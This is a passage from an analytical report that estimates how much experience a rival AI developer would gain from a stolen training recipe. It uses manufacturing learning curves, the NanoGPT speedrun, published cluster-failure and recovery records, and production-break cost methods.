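Mishina bases the case for peak output on the pattern of errors, although elapsed time fits the data best. The models that use elapsed time or cumulative output are wrong in the same direction for months at a stretch. They underestimate labour whenever it stops falling, because both measures keep rising while the plant winds down, whereas peak output stays flat. A standard test for such streaks rejects these two models and is inconclusive for the peak-output model. Correcting for any remaining streaks barely changes the peak-output estimate.

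This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Peak output and current output had a correlation of 0.996 over the first 31 months, so telling them apart depends almost entirely on the last nine. During most of those nine months, Boeing was also converting the plant to build the larger B-29, and Mishina concedes that the disruption may have hidden some continued learning.

The plant's history supports the statistical result, however. Boeing had bought 96% of the plant's wartime equipment by the end of 1942. The early skilled workers enlisted or became supervisors, and the number of women, most of them new to factory work, rose from under 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. Yet the plant, planned for 75 aircraft a month, delivered 362 in March 1944. The average time an aircraft spent in the building fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. Mishina concludes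 that the main learners were the managers who coordinated parts, suppliers and schedules, and that they learned by coping with each new level of output.

The only other study to have compared all three measures by 2011 reached the same result. Lapré, who co-wrote it, reports that in a factory making tire cord, the reinforcing fabric inside tires, peak output explained the learning curve much better than cumulative output or elapsed time. The study measured performance by waste, the share of product the factory had to scrap. Two plants are a small sample, but they made very different products, and the studies tracked different kinds of performance.

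If AI training works the same way, the leader's long history matters less than its largest successful run. But neither plant closely matches the rival's situation. Boeing built more aircraft in a building of fixed size, whereas AI developers usually reach a new scale by buying more chips. Boeing also increased output month by month until it reached its peak, while the rival jumps straight to the leader's scale. Mishina's estimates suggest that scaling up in small steps is cheaper, but the difference is not statistically significant.

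The jump to a zero penalty also comes only after the rival has completed its first run at the leader's scale, which may take several attempts. If the leader then finishes a run √5 times larger, the rival is 30% behind at an 80% ratio until it matches that run too. By this measure, the rival's delay depends mostly on when it can get enough chips and make them work together.

### Failures as experience

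Defects may predict learning better than output does. Lapré cites a 1997 study by Li and Rajagopalan in which cumulative defective units were a statistically stronger predictor of improvement than cumulative good units. Engineers learn more from a defect because it shows where the process is wrong, while a good unit mostly confirms what they already know.

The equivalent for AI training is the number of faults a team has diagnosed and fixed. Developers sometimes publish interruption records for a large run, so these faults are easier to count than tacit knowledge. Hardware faults rise roughly with the number of chips and the hours they run, so a count of faults behaves much like cumulative compute, in that most of it comes from recent runs. The count should grow more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more arithmetic per hour. If faults grew threefold a year instead of fivefold,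 the rival in the comparison would have a penalty of 31% after its one run.

A fault count is an awkward measure of experience, though, because an organisation with badly built clusters would accumulate faults fastest. Repeated faults also teach little, so a thousand failures of the same cable are closer to one lesson than to a thousand. Counting distinct kinds of fault would deal with both problems and fit Mishina's finding that repetition added little. The leader's incident logs might contain such a count, in which case a thief would have both the number and many of the fixes.

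### Small experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun

Developers do much of their learning before a large run begins. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and costly training run. As the previous section noted, work other than final training runs can take up most of a developer's research compute.

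If experiments took as much computing as the final runs, counting them would double the leader's total to 3.6 units and raise the rival's penalty from 21% to 51%. If they took three times as much, the penalty would be 89%, close to the figure for counting runs. But experimental results are the easiest kind of experience to write down, so a stolen recipe would supply many of them. An estimate that includes experiments therefore has to raise the transfer share as well as the leader's total.

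The NanoGPT speedrun provides a public record of this kind of learning. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model initially had 124 million weights, and contestants may change almost anything except the data. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 2.93 minutes in January 2025, over 21 successive records.

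A power curve fitted to those 21 records by least squares has an exponent of about 1.01, which means training time halved with each doubling of the number of records, a progress ratio of 50%. That is steeper than any curve in Dutton and Thomas's collection, where the lowest ratio was 55%. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives 85.56 seconds for record 78, in March 2026. The curve flattened to a ratio of about 68% from record 21 to record 78, so no single power curve describes the whole history.

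Both ratios are poor guides to how fast people learn from training runs. A record exists only if it beats the previous one, so a curve drawn through records can only go down, whereas an aircraft factory's data include every aircraft, good or bad. METR (2026) similarly notes that failed ideas do not appear in the contest's history.

Contestants told METR that most of their time went into ideas that did not work. One tried about 30 ideas over three days to get a single record, and another spent 25 hours on a different record, 20 of them on exploration that mostly failed. The ratio of attempts to records can be far higher when AI agents do the searching. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. A count of records would include only a handful of these runs.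 The agents' best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

Leaving failures out of the count does not necessarily distort the fitted ratio. If every record takes the same number of attempts, total attempts double whenever the number of records does, and the slope is unchanged. The ratio is distorted if later records take more attempts. For example, if the number needed grows in proportion to the record's place in the sequence, total attempts grow roughly with the square of the number of records. Counting attempts instead of records then halves the exponent, and a ratio of 50% becomes about 70%.

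Hours of work measure experience more directly than the number of records does. METR estimates, from interviews and an AI model's reading of the code changes, that people put about 1,650 hours into the first 82 records. The early gains took less work because contestants were mostly importing or adapting techniques that others had already invented. From about record 19 onwards, each 1% improvement took a roughly constant 16 hours or so, while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. Under the standard learning curve, which is a power curve, each further 1% should take longer than the last. METR calls its estimates highly uncertain and doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range, but on this evidence the standard curve has the wrong shape for the later part of the contest.

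Some of what people learn at this scale is useful at much larger ones. METR notes that Muon, a method for updating weights that contestants introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other gains shrink as models get larger. The October 2024 version of the speedrun was about three and a half times as fast as the original. When Jordan scaled it up to a model with 1.5 billion weights, it matched the older model's performance at about 40% of the cost, a 2.5-fold gain. Jordan expects some of the contest's techniques not to scale at all.

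Small-scale findings can even do harm if nobody checks them at full scale. Lapré reports that improvement projects at the tire-cord factory sped up waste reduction when they produced both an explanation and a working fix, but slowed it when they produced only an explanation. The projects that slowed it often came from the company's central research department, which had not developed its ideas far enough for a full-scale plant. An experiment on a small model should therefore count as less experience than its number of runs suggests, and perhaps as none until a larger run has confirmed the result.

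The speedrun also shows the difference between discovering a recipe and carrying one out. The code for every record is public, so anyone with the right chips can copy it and get nearly the full benefit of two years of work. METR describes a contestant who reran the previous record's code and got 86.74 seconds, less than 1% off the official time of 86.10. Improving the code is harder for a newcomer. One contestant's first record took about 70 hours, mostly spent learning the code and the submission process. But running the code takes little tacit knowledge because a run lasts a minute and a half on one machine with eight chips, so there is no large cluster to set up and hardly any time for a chip to fail.

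## Measured times for cluster bring-up and failure recovery

Training a frontier model requires setting up a large cluster and running it for months, during which chips can fail. Developers have published far more about failures than about bring-up, the work between delivery of the chips and stable training on all of them.

### From delivered chips to a stable job

Chips that train in step also pause and restart in step, so a data center's power draw can change abruptly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of models whose largest has 405 billion weights, describes instant swings of tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips pause or restart at once. Midday heat also slowed the largest model's training by 1 to 2%.

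The next step is burn-in, in which engineers run the new hardware under heavy load to find the parts that will fail early. A few bad machines can cause most of the job failures. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, and found 40 servers, under 2% of each cluster, that kept crashing jobs and that routine health checks had missed. Detecting these servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%. Slow machines are harder to spot than broken ones. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training at the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that about 0.5% of machines ran substantially slower than the rest and slowed the whole job, even though tests of individual chips showed nothing unusual.

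While bringing up RSC-1, Meta lost as much as 50 to 75% of its network bandwidth. It fixed this with adaptive routing, a switch feature that steers traffic around congested or faulty links. At ByteDance, network cards dropped out for a few seconds, which was long enough to crash a job. ByteDance fixed this partly by setting a longer timeout, which takes one line in a settings file. It also had to do physical quality control of cards, cables and switches, which each owner has to do on its own hardware.

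Engineers also test collective communication, in which many chips combine and share their results during training. ByteDance's engineers check the links among the chips inside one server, then between neighbouring servers. Opening all the connections can itself take a long time. A first round of fixes cut this to 361 seconds on 2,048 chips, and a second cut it to under 5 seconds. With both, connecting more than 10,000 chips took under 30 seconds.

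The first full-scale job can still reveal faults that none of these tests found. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips on which the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, in 2025. Initial validation went well, and tests on two to four servers showed no sign of trouble, but loading the data on 60 servers took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Each server's traffic looked normal, but together the servers sent the storage system so many small requests that they overwhelmed its index. Staff from several of the five organisations involved had to compare their records to find the cause. After they split the data files differently and changed some storage settings, loading took less than eight minutes.

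A stolen recipe would include the leader's version of such a fix. The fix would help less if the rival had bought a different storage system.

Some of this learning doesn't require the cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta rehearsed a job of that size on ordinary processors, with stand-ins for the code that runs on AI chips. In the rehearsal, one coordination step took 9 seconds, and engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. The step then took the same time on the real cluster. A rival waiting for its chips could rehearse in the same way, though this wouldn't reveal faults in the chips or in the code written for them.

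### Construction time and bring-up time

The best-known build time is for Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. Nvidia, which supplied the chips, announced in October 2024 that the facility and the supercomputer took 122 days to build, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI says it then expanded the cluster from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in 92 days. Meta's RSC clusters took a year and a half to bring into service. Kokolis and colleagues consider this quick and credit it to a mature, standard design.

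Construction accounts for most of the 122 days and the 18 months, and it depends on power, equipment, contractors and money. A rival that needs a new data centre has to wait for construction whether or not it has stolen anything. The 19 days reflect know-how more closely, but a first job can start well before 100,000 chips train together reliably.

xAI built Colossus in two phases of 100,000 chips each. The second phase took 75% as long as the first, which gives a progress ratio of 75% if the two are treated as a learning curve. This ratio is a poor estimate of the learning parameter because two points always fit a power curve exactly. The second phase also built on an existing site, so the time saved reflects both learning and work that xAI did not have to repeat. The ratio also describes construction more than operation.

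A 75% ratio would still imply only a modest delay. If an organisation's first bring-up takes 90 days, its second would take 68 and its fourth 51, so a rival bringing up its first cluster would take about 39 days longer than a leader bringing up its fourth. The rival would face this delay once per cluster rather than on every training run, and it could avoid some of it by renting a cluster that someone else had already brought up.

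Renting a cluster before it is ready has its own drawbacks. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly documented language models, says training began on a new machine that had not yet gone into production. Hardware faults usually caused the interruptions, and staff had to resubmit the job by hand each time.

### Why large jobs fail more often

Because one bad part can stop the whole job, doubling the number of chips roughly halves the time between failures. On Meta's research clusters, jobs on 8 chips averaged 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 7.9 hours. Kokolis and colleagues project 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips and about 14 minutes for 131,072.

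Large clusters fail often even when their parts are very reliable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training clusters, cites an estimate that if links between network cards and switches last five years on average, the first link in a 100,000-chip cluster would fail in under half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

### Checkpoints and effective training time

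A training job regularly saves a checkpoint so that it doesn't have to start over after a failure. According to Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk on training at Argonne National Laboratory, a checkpoint holds the weights, the running averages that the update rule keeps for each weight (about twice the size of the model), the current update size, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. For a model with 20 billion weights, the checkpoint is 232 gigabytes. Saving it stalled training for about 24 seconds, or 5 seconds when most of the writing happened in the background. Reloading it took about a minute.

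Effective training time is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training progress that is kept. For a long run that never waits in a queue, the formula from Kokolis and colleagues amounts to

E ≈ (1 − F × (u + c/2)) / (1 + w/c)

E is effective training time. F is the number of failures per day across the whole job, or the number of servers times the failure rate of each. The restart time is u, the interval between checkpoints is c, and w is how long each save holds up training, all measured in days. The numerator subtracts the time lost to failures, which for each failure is the restart time plus, on average, half a checkpoint interval of lost work. The denominator accounts for the time spent saving.

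Frequent checkpoints lose less work but interrupt training more. A standard result puts the best interval at about

c = √(2w/F)

Suppose a job fails every three hours, about the rate of unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3. A skilled team restarts in 10 minutes and pauses training for only 5 seconds to save a checkpoint. Its best interval between saves is about 5.5 minutes, which gives an effective training time of 92%. A less skilled team takes 40 minutes to restart, pauses for a minute to save, and saves once an hour. It loses 70 minutes to each failure, and the formula gives an effective training time of 60%. The formula is rough when a failure wastes so much of the time before the next one. A fuller calculation, which allows for failures during restarts, gives 66%.

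The second team could raise its result from 60% to 69% without any practice by changing its interval from an hour to the optimal 19 minutes. Shortening the 40-minute restart takes more work, because the team has to find the broken part among thousands.

A recovery process that works on a small cluster can be too slow for a large one. The 504-chip Solar Open cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or one every 78 hours. Manual recovery took a median of 3.3 hours, and checkpoints were mostly 2.2 hours apart, so each failure lost roughly 4.4 hours of training, or 6% of the time between failures. If the same team ran 16,384 chips with the same failure rate per chip, a failure would come every 2.4 hours, usually before the team had recovered from the last one, and the run would hardly advance. This supports the idea from the bomber plant that an organisation learns from each new level of output, since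 running 504 chips would not have forced the team to recover faster.

### What developers have recorded

The oldest detailed record, now mainly of historical interest, is *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). It describes how Meta trained OPT-175B, its replication of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested for bad servers, removed them and went back to the last checkpoint. Meta removed more than 100 servers in total, from which Zhang and colleagues infer at least 70 further automatic restarts. The loss also diverged several times, and engineers responded by lowering the update size and restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

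An engineering note titled *OPT-175B* estimates the training run's uptime at 52 to 59%. It calculates running time by dividing the computation the model needed by the highest speed the chips reached, so it may count some slow running as downtime.

By the time it trained Llama 3, Meta had automated most of the recovery from failures. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times, and 47 of those stops were planned. About 78% of the 419 unplanned stops came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three problems needed significant manual work, and the job spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on effective training.

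The RSC records cover 11 months, four million jobs and about 24,000 chips. RSC-1 had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and RSC-2 had 2.34, although Meta built both to the same template. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain part of the gap. RSC-1's rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 and did not fall steadily with experience. A driver bug, a new health check and a batch of bad network links were each the main problem at different times. New health checks often raised the measured rate by revealing failures that staff had previously missed.

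ByteDance's earlier system handled more than 100 restarts over several weeks on more than 10,000 chips. It found and fixed over 90% of faults automatically. Detecting and diagnosing a failure took less than 10 minutes on average, and the system made up the lost work within another 15 minutes. Effective training time was above 90% of the total.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that productive training took up to 97% of the time in a three-month job on 9,600 chips. When a job hangs, their system, ByteRobust, often replaces a whole group of suspect machines with standbys, though most of the suspects are healthy, instead of trying to identify the broken one. At most, this takes a few good servers out of use for a while, which wastes far less computing time than leaving thousands of chips idle during a diagnosis.

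Faults that produce no error message still take much longer to resolve. ByteRobust resolved an ordinary chip software error in 93 seconds on average but needed 71 minutes when the loss became an invalid number. In one case, engineers tested machines for more than eight hours to find a chip that occasionally computed wrong answers. Experience with one kind of job did not fully carry over to the next. ByteDance's code for training on long texts caused several failures when it was first deployed.

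The newest record, from Salpekar and colleagues, covers a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips. Effective training time was 95 to 97%, and there were 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's engineers traced 37 numerical faults to seven servers, but the investigations took between several hours and several days.

At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. A restart takes 10 minutes even after heavy optimisation, partly because opening the network connections takes about 200 seconds at that size, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000 chips. That would leave 8 productive minutes in every 18, or 44%. Their new method splits the chips into groups, so that when one group restarts, the others can continue. In an experiment on 98,000 chips, the method cut the stall to 3 minutes, which they calculate would raise effective training time to 80%.

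The 44% depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. A failure every 18 minutes means that each eight-chip server fails almost three times as often as in the 32,000-chip job. At that job's rate, a 100,000-chip job would have a failure every 50 minutes, and the old method would already give 80%.

To put the records in the table on a common scale, we assumed eight chips per server and durations of 60 days for OPT-175B and 90 and 30 days for ByteDance's two jobs. We left out restarts that ByteDance made to change code or data.

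| Run or cluster | Chips | Interruptions per 10,000 chip-days | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 | 17.6 | 52–59% |
| Meta, RSC-1, 2023–24 | about 16,000 | 8.1 | about 90% for the largest jobs |
| Meta, RSC-2, 2023–24 | about 8,000 | 2.9 | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 4.7 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, conventional model | 9,600 | 1.8 | up to 97% |
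| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 3.3 | slightly lower |
| Upstage, Solar Open, 2025 | 504 | 6.1 | – |
| Meta, recurring job, published 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.9 | 95–97% |

ByteDance's second model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Its training was interrupted almost twice as often as the first model's, on a cluster of the same size. Wan and colleagues say such models need more custom code, which leads to more rollbacks and restarts.

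### A curve through OPT-175B and Llama 3

These records give a direct but crude estimate of a progress ratio for AI training. OPT-175B had at least 105 hardware restarts in about 59,500 chip-days, or 17.6 per 10,000. Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in about 885,000 chip-days, or 4.7 per 10,000. If experience is measured as cumulative chip-days at the end of each run, it grew from 59,500 to 944,000, almost exactly four doublings. The interruption rate fell to 27% of its starting value, which gives a progress ratio of 72%.

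Meta's later job fits this curve well. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions, which implies about 2.4 million chip-days at their stated rate. Extended that far, the 72% curve predicts 2.6 interruptions per 10,000 chip-days, and the actual rate was 2.9.

The agreement is probably luck, because the ratio changes completely depending on which events are counted. Zhang and colleagues counted restarts due to hardware, and inferred two-thirds of them, while the Llama 3 figure also includes software faults.

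| Events counted for OPT-175B | Events counted for Llama 3 | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All hardware restarts (105) | All unexpected interruptions (419) | 72% |
| All hardware restarts (105) | Hardware interruptions (about 327) | 68% |
| Manual restarts only (35) | All unexpected interruptions (419) | 95% |
| Manual restarts only (35) | Major manual interventions (3) | 27% |

Comparing manual work with manual work gives a ratio of 27%, steeper than any in the manufacturing surveys. That figure mostly reflects automation, because Meta's engineers wrote software to do what they had previously done by hand, and a thief can copy that software.

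The fit also leaves out most of Meta's experience. The RSC clusters alone ran for more than 150 million chip-hours, or over six million chip-days, and including them raises the ratio from 72% to about 83%. Meta also trained other large models between the two runs. The two runs used different machines. OPT-175B ran in Microsoft's cloud, so its failure rate partly reflects Microsoft's maintenance, and Llama 3 used a newer generation of chips.

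Failure rates can differ widely for reasons other than experience. The same company ran both RSC clusters, but RSC-1 failed 2.8 times as often as RSC-2. On a 72% learning curve, an organisation would need about three doublings of experience to reduce its failure rate by that factor.

Even a reliable ratio for interruptions would be a poor guide to delay, because fast recovery can make up for frequent failures. A rival running 16,384 chips with OPT-175B's failure rate would have a failure about every 50 minutes. With the skilled team's 10-minute restarts and 5-second saves, it would still spend about three-quarters of its time training.

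### How much time poor recovery costs

A run that needs 90 days of useful training takes 100 days if effective training time is 90% of the total, and 150 days if it is 60%. Poor recovery therefore adds about 50 days per run. A leader at 97% would finish in 93 days, 57 days before a rival at 60%.

Sixty per cent is a reasonable low figure for a competent rival, since it is close to what Meta managed on OPT-175B, when engineers did much of the recovery by hand. A weaker team could fall below that, as the Solar Open arithmetic shows, but it would probably have to stop and fix its recovery system before continuing.

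The time lost grows with the length of the run. A typical frontier run at the end of 2026 would take seven to eight months on Epoch AI's trend. If that is the elapsed time at 90%, the same run at 60% would take almost four months longer.

The rival won't necessarily lose this time on every run. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost much of its progress on one large model because it kept going back to old checkpoints. The developer then improved its training software, saved checkpoints more often and made jobs save their progress before shutting down. A month later, its run of a 123-billion-parameter model was more stable and lost less progress to restarts.

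Buying more chips is a poor substitute for learning to recover from failures, because each additional chip causes more of them. On the fuller calculation, the less skilled team in the earlier example would train only about 23% faster with 50% more chips, even if restarts took no longer on the bigger cluster.

The 50 days do not include time lost to slow running, because a job that runs slowly without stopping still counts as effective. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs had at least one slow component and finished about 35% late on average. ByteDance's tuning during its two runs raised the share of the chips' capacity used for training by 25% and 58% over the starting level. A rival with the recipe would get the tuned code but might have to adjust it for its own cluster.

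Much of what a team needs to recover from failures is public. Meta released the code for OPT-175B and a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call. PyTorch, the open-source software that many developers train with, has a built-in recorder that logs communication between chips. Meta used it to diagnose stalled Llama 3 jobs. ByteDance and Meta have also published detailed designs for their newer recovery systems.

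Foreman's tools, which are in public code repositories, reserve spare servers, detect when a job has stopped producing output, and restart it on a different set of machines. In May 2026, a job at Argonne stopped producing output after step 37 while nobody was attending. The software waited 30 minutes, stopped the job, replaced one server, and relaunched the job four seconds later. The wait caused most of the delay, and with 100,000 chips it would be longer than the expected time between failures.

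Such tools can't rescue a run whose settings are wrong. When Foreman's team tried a model with 80 billion weights, three different methods for updating the weights all produced invalid numbers within 14 steps. Restarting would have repeated the failure. The fix was to increase the update size more gradually at the start and limit oversized updates.

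## How much experience a written recipe carries

The eight-run example set the transfer share, θ, at 0.5 without any evidence. Nobody appears to have measured θ for AI training, so the evidence has to come from factories, shipyards and laboratories that tried to move knowledge from one place to another. Their success depended on where the knowledge was, and an AI developer's experience is in at least four places:

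- Some is in code and tools, such as ByteDance's recovery software. A thief who copies the software also gets the lessons of the failed jobs behind it.
- Some is in equipment. By the time a cluster has trained a large model, engineers have removed its worst servers and cables. The rival can order the same parts, but it has to find the bad ones in its own delivery.
- Some is in routines, such as who answers an alarm at night and which tests a job must pass before launch. A manual can describe a routine, but people have to practise it before it works.
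- The rest is in people, who learn to tell a harmless jump in the loss from a dangerous one. A thief gets this only by hiring them or talking to them.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, copying the code transfers nearly all the gains, so θ is close to 1. A frontier run depends on all four, but a copied file contains only the first and a description of the third.

### Pricing what a factory forgets

US defence cost estimators split up experience in much this way when a factory stops making a product for months, because of a strike or a late order, and then starts again at a higher cost. Their method comes from George Anderlohr's 1969 article "What Production Breaks Cost". Miller (2019), in *A Second Generation Upgrade to Anderlohr's Retrograde Method for Broken Learning*, lists its five parts: personnel learning (what the workers know), supervisory learning (what their managers know), continuity (the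 physical set-up of the production line and the flow of work along it), methods (the sequence of operations) and tooling (the special equipment).

The estimator gives each part a weight, judges how much of it the break destroyed, and adds up the weighted losses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending, considers the method best practice. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* gives an example of a six-month break in which the factory loses 30.9% of its learning.

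The table compares GAO's example with an illustration for a stolen recipe, using the same weights for both. The illustration assumes the recipe supplies all the methods and half of the tooling, because it includes the training and recovery software but no hardware.

| Part of the learning | GAO's weight | Lost in a six-month break (GAO) | Missing from a stolen recipe (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
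| Personnel | 30% | 51% | 100% |
| Supervisors | 20% | 19% | 100% |
| Continuity | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Tooling | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Methods | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 30.9% | 77.5% |

GAO notes that a break in production usually affects methods least, as long as the factory has documented them. Documented methods are also the easiest for a thief to take. In the example, the factory's largest losses are in personnel and continuity, neither of which a thief gets.

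On these weights, the recipe preserves 22.5% of the leader's learning. That isn't yet θ, because Anderlohr's method measures learning by the cost it has saved, while θ is a share of experience. Gillespie and Hamilton (2011), in *A Closed-Form Solution for the Production-Break Retrograde Method*, give a formula that converts one into the other. With b positive, as in the earlier formulas, it is

X = [F⁻ᵇ + L × (1 − (F − 1)⁻ᵇ)]^(−1/b)

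F is the number of the next unit to be made, L is the share of learning lost, and X is the unit on the original curve that costs as much as the first unit after the break. In Miller's example, a factory on an 80% curve makes 10 units and then loses 45% of its learning. Its next unit costs as much as its third did.

A restart at position X gives credit for X − 1 of the F − 1 units already made, so

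θ = (X − 1) / (F − 1)

For a leader with eight runs on an 80% curve, F is 9. A loss of 77.5% gives an X of 1.53 and a θ of only 0.07. If the recipe also supplied all the tooling, θ would be 0.09.

| Share of the leader's savings that the recipe preserves | θ (eight runs, p = 80%) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.38 |
| 85% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.71 |

θ is well below the share of savings because the first savings on a learning curve take the least experience. The leader's second run alone brought 41% of everything it saved over eight runs. A recipe that preserves half the savings has therefore mostly spared the rival the easy part.

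The gap between the share of savings a recipe preserves and θ widens as the leader does more runs. If the leader had done 16 runs instead of eight, a recipe that preserved 70% of the savings would give a θ of 0.28 instead of 0.38. The progress ratio has little effect. With 30% of the savings preserved, θ stays between about 0.08 and 0.11 for any ratio from 70% to 90%.

These figures are rough because each loss is an expert's guess, and Gillespie and Hamilton warn that the result is good to no more than one or two significant digits. They also note that Anderlohr counted from the last unit made, whereas GAO counts from the next one due. They ignore the difference, which is at most one unit. With only eight runs, though, one unit is an eighth of the leader's experience, and using Anderlohr's version raises θ from 0.09 to 0.20. His version also credits one run to a rival that keeps nothing,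 so the GAO version is the better choice here. The θ of 0.5 in the eight-run example requires the recipe to preserve 74% of the leader's savings by Anderlohr's count and 79% by GAO's.

The weights are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. GAO says they vary with the production situation, and in its example, workers and supervisors account for half the learning. AI developers have moved much of that work into software, as Meta did with failure recovery before it trained Llama 3. If tools and methods accounted for 70% of a leader's learning, and a thief got all of that share, θ would be 0.38.

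Higher costs after a production break don't necessarily mean that anything was forgotten, either. *The cost of production breaks* (1987) presents a mathematical model in which unit cost jumps even with no forgetting, because the producer has less time left and gets diminishing returns from hurrying. Similarly, a rival in a rush could pay more for its first run than its lack of experience explains.

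### Shipyards, a car plant and factories abroad

Anderlohr's method relies on judgement, but economists have also tried to measure transfer from production records. The wartime Liberty shipyards are a useful case because different companies built the same standard ship. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that yards that began production later were more productive than those that began early. But once a yard was building ships, it did not appear to benefit from what other yards were learning.

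In this report's notation, θ was above zero at first and close to zero afterwards. The earlier calculation assumed that a rival with continuing access to the leader's files keeps receiving half of what the leader learns. If AI developers resemble shipyards, the rival would receive much less, perhaps because an organisation with its own habits and equipment finds other people's lessons harder to use. But a thief who can read every change to the leader's code probably learns more than one shipyard learned about another.

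Something other than knowledge may explain the late starters' advantage. Thompson attributes most of Calship's gains to investment and lower quality. A yard that opened later could have started with better equipment or accepted lower quality from the beginning, and either would make it look like a fast learner. Likewise, an AI rival could seem to have absorbed the recipe when it had instead bought more chips or settled for a worse model.

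Even yards building the same ship started at very different levels of productivity. Calship's first ship took 64% more labour than Oregon's, which on an 80% curve corresponds to a 4.6-fold difference in experience. A single rival's first run would therefore be weak evidence about θ, because ordinary variation among newcomers could easily hide the effect of the recipe.

Forgetting also affects the recipe's value. Argote and colleagues found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. If so, the leader's files might contain lessons that its current staff have forgotten, and an old incident log could be worth more to a rival than its age suggests. But Thompson estimated much less forgetting at the same shipyards, which weakens this argument for a high θ.

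A car factory gives better evidence on where knowledge ends up. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used data on hundreds of processes at a major carmaker's assembly plant. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. The economists consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For instance, a worker can report a recurring defect, and once engineers have changed the process, the next worker benefits without knowing the history.

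This favours a higher θ than GAO's weights imply, since GAO puts half the weight on people. But it doesn't show how much a thief could copy, because workers' knowledge can go into a procedure, which a thief can steal, or into an altered machine, which stays in the plant. At an AI developer, more of that knowledge probably goes into files, because the equivalent of altering a machine is often changing code.

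When a factory adds a second shift, the new crew uses the same line and procedures as the first but hasn't done the job before. Comparing the shifts can therefore help separate the effect of workers' experience from the effect of everything else. Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*, used this situation to study how much learning passes from one shift to the next, which they note bears on where an organisation's knowledge lies. An AI developer could run the same test by giving its full code base and documents to engineers who had never worked on a large run. Having them work on a new cluster would make the result close to a direct measurement of θ.

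Economists have also measured transfer by its cost. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, studied the transfer of manufacturing know-how between plants in different countries. He measured the value of all the resources needed to make a transfer succeed, as an indication of how hard the technology is to move. This measure suits a rival with plenty of money, which cares less about how much of the experience is in the files than about the cost of supplying the rest. That cost should fall with repetition, because an organisation that has already made one outsider's recipe work has the team and tools to adapt the next.

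For AI, θ determines the equivalent cost. On an 80% curve, a rival's first run costs θ⁻ᵇ times as much as the leader's, so with a θ of 0.2, a run that costs the leader $400 million costs the rival about $670 million. Transfers between a multinational firm's own plants should be cheaper than transfers by theft, because the firm can send engineers along with the drawings and a thief cannot.

### Instructions that were not enough

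The best-known case for a low θ comes from the TEA laser, a type of gas laser. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build it and published the results in 1974 as *The TEA Set*. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalls that anyone who tried to build one from written articles ended up with something that looked like a laser but did not work.

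One reason was the length of the wire between the laser's capacitor and its top electrode. The capacitor is large and heavy, so someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire was then so long that its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The articles omitted this because nobody had understood that it mattered.

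On this evidence, θ for a published description can be zero. But the missing knowledge would fit in one sentence, and a builder who learned it would have most of what they needed. A learning curve instead describes steady gains from repetition. A rival in AI could similarly lose months to one undocumented setting, then catch up within days of finding it.

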